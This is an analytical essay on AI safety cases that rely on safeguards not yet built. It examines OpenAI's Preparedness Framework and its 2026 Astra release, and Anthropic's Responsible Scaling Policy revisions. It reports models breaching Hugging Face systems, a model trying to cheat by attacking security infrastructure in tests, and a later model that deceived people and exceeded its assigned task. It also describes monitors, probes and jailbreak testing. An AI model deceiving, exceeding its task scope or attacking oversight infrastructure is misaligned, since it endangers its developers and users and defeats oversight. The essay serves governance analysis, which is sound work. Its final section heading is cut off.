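# Safety arguments that rest on mitigations which have not yet been built

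## What a safety argument claims when its controls do not exist yet

Suppose an AI developer writes, "This model is safe to deploy because we will monitor it." This safety argument rests on a promised mitigation, which is a safeguard that the argument relies on but that does not yet exist or work. The promise could also be about security against theft of the model, or about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The problem is older than AI. Regulators have licensed nuclear reactors, approved drugs and permitted gas projects while some of the controls or evidence were still missing.

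The developer concludes, in the present tense, that the model is safe. This conclusion assumes that some users will try to do harm with the model, that a monitor will be running when they try, that it will catch most of them early enough for staff to step in, and that whatever it misses will be small enough to accept. The developer can learn something about how many users attempt harm from experience with earlier models. But the assumption that a monitor will be running is a forecast about the company itself, which has to build the monitor on time and then keep paying for it. The assumption that it will catch most attempts is a forecast about the performance of software nobody has measured. If the developer were already monitoring the model, an auditor could ask to see the logs.

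### Safety cases and the terms that go with them

Engineers call the full-length version of such an argument a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how AI developers might use one, with four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the safety case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

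Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million a year. The scope includes an AI assistant that watches what users do and flags suspected violations to a member of staff, as well as assumptions about how well safeguards work. If the assistant does not exist on release day, the safety case therefore describes a different system from the one users will get, and even a flawless argument for that system does not apply to the released one.

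The monitor matters little in that sketch, because the main argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for AI to take this form. They also expected the argument to stop working once a model could do serious damage. Its developer would then have to show that something prevents the damage, and in October 2024 there were no well-established methods for showing that. Promised safeguards become tempting at this point, when the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak and cannot yet show that it can prevent the damage.

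Residual risk is the risk that remains given the safeguards actually working. Credit is the amount by which reviewers lower their estimate of risk because of a particular safeguard. If they would rate a model "high risk" with no monitor and "low risk" with one, and they write "low" before the monitor is built, they have given it full credit in advance. A gate is a decision point, such as release or an operating licence, that the developer may not pass until a stated safeguard works.

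A performance standard defines what it means for a safeguard to "work" by setting a measurable result that it must achieve, before anyone builds it. For the monitor, the standard might be a minimum share of staged attacks detected, with a limit on false alarms. Interim exposure is the risk people bear between the start of an activity and the arrival of the promised safeguard. It is the easiest of these quantities to overlook, because an assessment that describes only the finished arrangement omits it.

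A safety case can still legitimately include controls that do not exist yet. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers write them for the moment of deployment, when they should begin at the start of development and continue until the system is retired. A safety case begun that early has to contain planned controls. The problem arises if those controls still have not been built when someone uses the document to approve a release. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision without making anything safer.

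### Frameworks and thresholds

A safety case concerns one system, while a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for all its most advanced models. The framework links safeguards and decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only basic technical training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The count predates February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). Developers write thresholds before their models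 reach them, and few build safeguards for a level of ability that no model yet has, so a framework nearly always contains promises.

### From research idea to outside check

"Does not exist yet" can describe a monitor that engineers finished last week and will switch on tomorrow, or one that depends on an unsolved research problem. The stages below use the monitor as the example.

| Stage | Evidence it can supply | What stays unknown |
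|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Reasons to think the method could work, perhaps a small laboratory result | Whether anyone can build it |
| Specified design | A performance standard, a budget, a schedule | Whether the finished monitor will meet the standard |
| Built | Working software that engineers can inspect | How many attacks it misses |
| Tested | Detection and false-alarm rates in staged attacks | How it fares against real attackers who adapt |
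| Operating | Alarms, response times and failures in live use | Misses that nobody noticed |
| Checked by outsiders | Results from people who did not build it | Whether those results survive the next change to the model |

In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes safeguards in use from research directions. Classifiers, smaller models that screen what goes into and comes out of a larger one, were in use by mid-2025, while monitoring through interpretability was a research direction. The Forum's account of testing also shows why a safeguard that has been built may not work in operation. Components that work alone can have weaknesses in combination, so developers test them both ways. Results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, so many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect an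 attacker to have. A working safeguard can still become less effective as attackers find ways around it.

A tested safeguard can also become untested again when the model changes. The Forum describes probes, simple detectors trained to read a model's internal activity for signs of harmful output or deception. They take little compute to run but generally need retraining for each new version of the model, so a developer whose probe was well tested on last year's model has only a promising design for this year's. Testing can also reveal weaknesses in a safeguard. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, a technique known as unlearning, but the Forum warns that modest further training may restore that knowledge.

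Outsiders can start checking early, by reviewing a design or attacking a monitor before launch. Their independence from the organisation is useful at any stage because, as the Forum notes, internal teams know the system best but may share their organisation's blind spots.

Plans count as some evidence. Buhl and colleagues include documented plans and processes, such as incident response plans, among the materials of a safety case. A detailed, funded plan supports the claim that the company intends to build the monitor and has thought about how, but it gives almost no support to the claim that the monitor will catch attackers.

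### Condition, credit or plan

A promise can do different work in different arguments, and much of the confusion about promised mitigations comes from mixing the uses up.

A developer that says "We will not release the model until the monitor works" makes the monitor a condition of release. Its estimate of risk doesn't depend on a forecast that the monitor will be built, because the model won't be released without it. The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which sixteen companies initially accepted, take this form. Signatories agree to proceed only if they assess that residual risks would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, generalises the pattern to commitments that if a model has a given capability, given mitigations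 must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary.

Conditions can bind a developer less than they appear to. "Would stay below" lets a developer count safeguards it has not finished. Karnofsky's paper also allows for escape clauses, under which a company may stop complying if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company free to rewrite its pledge at any time has not committed to anything. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, replied that a completely new kind of risk framework was always likely to change dramatically. He may be right, but a condition that the developer can remove gives outsiders much less assurance than one controlled by a regulator.

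A developer who argues that "the risk is low because the monitor is coming" counts a planned control as if it already reduced the risk, and starts the activity before the control exists. If the monitor is late, the risk estimate was too low for everyone exposed during the delay. Grading a company's plans is different, because the grade measures the quality of its policy and doesn't make its models less dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades company policies partly on whether they include credible plans to develop assurance processes. It gave one framework 10 per cent on that criterion for acknowledging that current mitigations are insufficient.

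In the third use, the plan does not affect today's assessment, as in "we are building a monitor, and we have assessed the risk without it." Anthropic's policy provides for something close to this in its risk reports, which list the mitigations in place on a stated date, assess the remaining risk, and put future plans under a separate heading. The separation is imperfect, since the policy also allows a report to describe mitigations that the company plans to implement soon.

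A reader can usually tell how a safety argument uses a promised mitigation by imagining the argument without the promise. If the estimate of risk would have to go up, the promise was used as credit. If the developer could release the model sooner, the promise was a condition of release. If neither the estimate nor the release decision would change, the promise was a plan.

### A missing safeguard and missing evidence

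Sometimes the safeguard already exists, and the developer promises evidence that it works. For example, a monitor may be running, but nobody has measured how many attacks it misses, and the developer commits to publishing a test within six months. Similarly, patients can take a drug approved before its confirmatory trial, and it may well work, but the trial has yet to confirm this.

A promise to build a safeguard fails differently from a promise to show that an existing one works. Everyone knows that a safeguard contributes nothing to safety until it is built, so a delay prolongs a known gap, which more engineering can close. When the evidence is missing instead, the safeguard could contribute anything from nothing to all that the developer hoped for, and only a test can settle which. If testing eventually shows that it never gave any protection, the exposure in the meantime was far larger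 than anyone had assumed. Yet a developer with a product on the market has little reason to hurry a test that might come out badly.

### Three answers

The strictest view is that a promised mitigation should count for nothing until it works. This follows from the starting assumption of a safety case, that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. It also fits the experience of AI safeguards so far: Buhl and colleagues observed in 2024 that users had found it easy to get around models' trained refusals. Some of the sharpest critics of current practice lean this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that frontier frameworks fall short of even the basic risk-management standards of a mature industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* calls on Anthropic to reverse its retreat from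 pause commitments. But strictness causes delays, including to useful products. It can also distort reporting, because if crossing a threshold triggers an expensive requirement or a halt, the developer has a motive to find that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund list this problem among Anthropic's reasons for changing course.

A middle answer is to give planned safeguards credit under stated conditions. Its supporters can point out that giving no credit to anything unbuilt treats a monitor due to start tomorrow the same as one that is still a research idea. They would ask for a named safeguard, a performance standard, a deadline, the money to build it, and someone with the power to stop the activity if the deadline is missed. They would also want exposure kept small in the meantime, for example through staged release. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers starting with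 a small, closely watched group and widening access as they validate the controls. One worry is that the people who want to proceed usually write the conditions, and another is that stopping an activity is harder than not starting it.

The remaining answer is to accept a public plan, because stopping has costs and rivals will continue. Anthropic argues in its policy that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), Karnofsky proposes releasing risk management practices early and improving them through use, because he thinks waiting for mature versions would take too long. In his post on *Responsible Scaling Policy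 v3* (2026), he acknowledges that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people.

This last position is compatible with giving a promise no credit. Someone can hold that the unbuilt monitor does not lower today's risk, that the risk is therefore high, and that the company should go ahead anyway because the alternatives are worse. Strict reviewers disagree with supporters of conditional credit about how large the risk is, and with those who would accept a public plan about what to do given that risk.

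Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, initially reacted negatively but came to accept a cautious version of the third view. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a pledge it would not honour. But they note that a pause, because it requires a sacrifice, would have been a credible signal that the danger was real, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending release will not have the same effect. They also note that the company still sets its own goals and largely assesses its own work, and that other developers may copy the weaker commitment without the added openness. The case for this view depends heavily on whether the race is as Anthropic describes it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has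 not yet arisen".

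## OpenAI's unspecified safeguards for its highest risk level, and the Astra model

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a capability threshold called Critical, above which the company needs safeguards even while it is still developing a model. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so it wrote that it would stop development until it had. In August 2026 its tests suggested that a model named Astra might have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI released the model four weeks later.

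### A threshold with no safeguards listed

The current version of the framework dates from April 15, 2025. It covers a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

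For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires security controls that protect the model itself, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. An appendix gives examples, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users ask, checking their identity, cutting off internet access and logging every action in a database that nobody can edit. It also describes how to test most of these. For instance, staff can test a monitor by training a model to be hostile and measuring how many of its harmful actions the monitor catches. OpenAI calls the list illustrative and warns that many of the techniques need further research, so even the High standard relies partly on safeguards that are not fully developed.

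For Critical models, the same table lists no safeguards in any of the three categories, but contains an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

One strength of this rule is that OpenAI did not rely on safeguards it could not yet describe, and made them a condition of continuing development. But the table ends the halt once OpenAI *specifies* a standard, so read alone, it would let development resume before any safeguards had been built. Other passages partly address this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, though OpenAI did not define what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on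 the 2025 version, objected that this phrase could apply to any level of dangerous capability and so conveys almost nothing. It noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The framework requires staff to set a performance standard for each safeguard, consisting of a way to measure its effect and a minimum result, but OpenAI did not commit to publishing the minimum. The decisions also stay within OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as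 OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. It did not invoke that clause in its posts about Astra.

### August 7 to September 3, 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that during testing some of its models had breached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident prompted OpenAI to start tightening security in its research environments before it had said anything about Astra's abilities.

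OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Work that already met the requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

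OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and the training process rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned such run was still on hold while the company trained and tested at a smaller scale. Some training and evaluation of Astra met the new security requirements and went ahead, while a "significant number" of other workloads waited. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

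On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed the restart on September 1 and announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

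Outsiders therefore learned in a single post that the model was Critical, that the large run had resumed four days earlier, and that the company considered its safeguards good enough. They had two days to respond before the release.

### The safeguards OpenAI built

Much of what OpenAI had promised on August 7 was in place by September 3. The company now required stronger isolation in its research environments for any workload that ran model-written code. It designed the network controls so that a break-in at one point would not, by itself, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. It had also added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it.

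The monitoring changed most. Before August, OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, probes run at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. When they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and every use of tools by Astra.

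OpenAI estimated that the monitor uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that devotes that much computing power to running a monitor has done far more than plan one. However, outsiders cannot work out from this figure or the response times how many harmful actions the monitor misses, and OpenAI reported at release that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

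For misuse by customers, OpenAI published a more direct measure. It tested both models on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. OpenAI also uses classifiers, looks for abuse after the fact, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. But the refusal rates come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own tests, and a real attacker can keep trying new prompts. OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on the safeguards when it judged them sufficient on September 1.

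OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that protect the public product. Since OpenAI modelled this test on the Hugging Face incident, Astra's result is good evidence that training had corrected a failure the company already knew about, but weaker evidence about failures nobody had yet seen.

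### Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule

OpenAI had written "halt further development", but it paused only some development. Whether that broke the rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. The table requires a halt for models that have Critical capabilities, and until September OpenAI said only that Astra might have them. On a narrow reading, OpenAI did not have to halt development in August, and everything it paused went beyond its promise.

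Under the narrow reading, uncertainty does not trigger the halt, so a developer can keep training a possibly Critical model for as long as its tests remain inconclusive, and has a reason not to hurry them. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company *forecasts* will become Critical, although that passage does not mention a halt. Treating August 7 as the trigger fits the purpose of the rule better. Fortune went further and reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that its policy committed it to pausing model development at that point.

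If the rule did apply from August 7, OpenAI did not follow it as ordinarily read, because it continued some of Astra's training. The company's best defence would be that the table requires a halt only until a standard is specified. By August 7 OpenAI had a list of strengthened security requirements, and it paused the work that did not meet them. On this view, the halt applied to each workload separately and ended when that workload complied. OpenAI did not make this argument explicitly, but it fits what the company did.

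The defence is incomplete, though. On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weeks since the Hugging Face incident defining stronger security requirements and had "started implementing" them, which suggests it was still working out the standard. The requirements published on August 7 dealt mainly with security and monitoring, and did not cover how well aligned a Critical model had to be or how reliably it had to resist misuse.

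OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about which problem the two-week pause was meant to address. In August, the company gave no start or end date for the pause and cited both Hugging Face and Astra as reasons for slowing down. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. But in September, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. If the incident was the main cause, the pause is poor evidence that the written rule can stop a training run.

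A complete halt would also have had drawbacks for safety. Staff need to run a model to test it, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Stopping training also doesn't make an existing model safer. By the time the tests showed what Astra could do, somebody could already have stolen its weights, and the model could already have misbehaved during an experiment. Isolating and monitoring the work that continued probably reduced the interim risk more than only halting training would have. This reasoning supports letting some tests of Astra go ahead, but it gives much less support to restarting the largest run, which was intended to produce Astra's successors.

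So OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule but not its literal wording. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presenting the August measures as keeping a promise to act if capabilities outpaced work on safety and alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign. To her, pacing means that companies take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort legitimate but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company. Axios observed that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

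### The Critical standard

OpenAI comes closest to publishing a Critical standard in a passage of its September 1 post headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. They must also rapidly detect and contain misaligned model actions that could cause significant harm. OpenAI adds that such a model must meet a very high standard of alignment.

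These demands are more specific than the 2025 table because they identify what the safeguards have to prevent. But they contain no numbers, so readers cannot use them to determine whether a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent was high enough for Astra to pass. OpenAI published them 25 days after its first warning about Astra, four days after restarting the large run, and in the same post as its favourable verdict. The company may have set precise internal limits much earlier. It mentions "higher bars" for the large run, and the framework never required it to publish them. Without seeing those limits, though, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set them before or after it knew Astra's results.

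OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 18 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposed a stricter principle, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. No newer version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December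 2026, three months after the release of the first Critical model.

The organisation responsible for the framework was changing in the same period. The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. The arrangement could work well, but someone must have the time to write a Critical standard that covers misuse, misalignment and security together.

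### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November safeguards

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

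GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in OpenAI's 2026 record of a safety requirement stopping a release. The company tested the finished model, found the result inadequate and gave up a product it had been about to sell. Williams and Freund argue that a sacrifice makes a safety warning credible, and that applies here, although OpenAI still had a new model on the market, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI has not published the standard, so outsiders know that GPT-6.1 fell below it but not by how much.

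On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that it was much better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the company rejected the next version for failing to stay within its scope. A model that deceives people endangers the company testing it as well as customers, which is why the Critical rule covers development. Jain similarly told reporters that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and after release.

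On November 18, OpenAI described its safeguards stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff begin to use them, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

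The 35-second limit is the kind of measurable requirement that was missing from the Critical row in 2025, and an auditor could time it. However, it covers only the last step, because the clock starts when somebody gives the instruction. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, up to an hour could pass before that, between the monitoring system flagging a concern and staff deciding to pause the work.

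## Anthropic's promised safeguards, from AI Safety Levels to a public roadmap

Like OpenAI, Anthropic left the highest levels of its framework blank, but it promised to fill in the next level by a deadline that depended on how capable its models became. It later withdrew that promise and kept another about the level below. In 2026, it replaced most of its promises about future safeguards with a public list of goals.

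### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) specified ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. The company thought that any standard it wrote for later levels would soon be out of date, so it said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

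It is unclear exactly what Anthropic had to define. A footnote says that an ASL number refers mainly to a set of safety measures, which suggests that Anthropic owed the public a description of the ASL-4 safeguards. But the passages setting out the commitment mention only ASL-4 capabilities and "warning sign" evaluations, which test whether a model is getting close to those capabilities. Anthropic had to define these before it trained any model past the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests. On this narrower reading, Anthropic could define the safeguards later.

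The policy also required Anthropic to stop training a model that came close to the next level until the company had defined that level and put the required security in place. This was stricter than OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which ends the halt once a standard has been written. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic planned a safety margin so that it could stop in time. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the level of real concern. This margin was itself a promised mitigation, and Anthropic only partly delivered it. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its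 techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It then replaced the fixed number with a more general requirement.

Anthropic offered only a guess at the safeguards for ASL-4. Security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly, even for a state helped by many employees and by the model itself. Research in interpretability and other fields would have to support a positive case that the models would not try to undermine safety measures. Outside auditors would check the results. Anthropic expected the security to require new research and several years of planning.

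Anthropic changed the promise before it had to keep it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards only. Version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, dropped the commitment to define each level's tests one level ahead. Anthropic explained that thresholds in different fields do not naturally group into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2 followed on May 14. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

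Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the promised warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

Anthropic kept part of the promise as worded in 2023. It had published thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but had said little about the safeguards beyond stating that ASL-4 security would protect a model's weights from theft by states. It left the rest to "a future update" and set a later deadline, promising to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. Version 3.0 removed the ASL-4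 standards before Anthropic believed it had reached those higher levels.

Formally, Anthropic did not break the promise in May 2025, because it had withdrawn it less than two months earlier. The spokesperson objected to the idea that the company could change its policy at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. The detailed changelog recorded the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentioned only the replacement promise. An auditor who relied on the 2023 deadline would have needed to read every revision to learn that it no longer applied.

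### The ASL-3 safeguards, planned and delivered

Anthropic has a better record on ASL-3. In October 2024 it published what it called non-binding descriptions of the safeguards it was building. There would be four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, with lighter restrictions for vetted partners
- classifiers to screen prompts and answers as the model produced them
- slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards
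- rapid repair when somebody found a new jailbreak

Anthropic delivered the main parts of this plan. Obsolete reported that Opus 4 came with "constitutional classifiers", which look for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with better detection of jailbreaks, supported by payments to people who find them. Anthropic's later summary of its ASL-3 protections also includes exemptions for trusted users. The company had turned a laboratory method into a working product within 20 months of its first policy, and it activated the safeguards when it released the model instead of promising to add them later.

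Security is harder to compare. The October 2024 plan listed 17 kinds of control, from software inventories to decoy model weights that would expose an intruder, and Anthropic said many were already in place. Its later summary mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". The standard also became narrower. The 2023 policy required enough security that even states could not steal the weights without significant expense. By May 2025 the standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Version 2.2, issued in the month of the release, also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

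Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is reasonable, and a narrower standard does not prove that the controls were weak. But Anthropic was still deciding which attackers the standard covered in the same month that it judged it had met the standard.

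Anthropic also relaxed its test for misuse. In 2023 it said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model until experts had thoroughly red-teamed it, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and found no risk of catastrophe. By 2025 red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to *consistently* extract seriously dangerous help. A real system might pass the later test, but in adopting it Anthropic accepted that some attacks would succeed.

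Version 2.2 addressed the risk before safeguards were ready more directly than most promises do. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not immediately provide, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security.

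### Requirements become plans and recommendations

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. Another was that, although it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, it thought higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its own SL5 security standard, meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

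Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. There, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to complete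 security research projects, monitor its development work, assess its models' alignment, improve its red-teaming and publish reports on risk.

Anthropic's plan mostly describes work to be done, rather than the result that the recommendation calls for. Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security at the equivalent threshold, so Anthropic has turned protection against theft by states from a requirement on itself into a recommendation for everyone. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do.

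Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety. If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match that safeguard but will not necessarily delay development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that these rules omit what he considers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards.

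Anthropic then revised the policy four times, with version 3.4 taking effect on July 8, 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic can still pause when the policy does not require it, version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over external reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 clarified that the pace-of-progress test for automated research is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

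### The Roadmap's record

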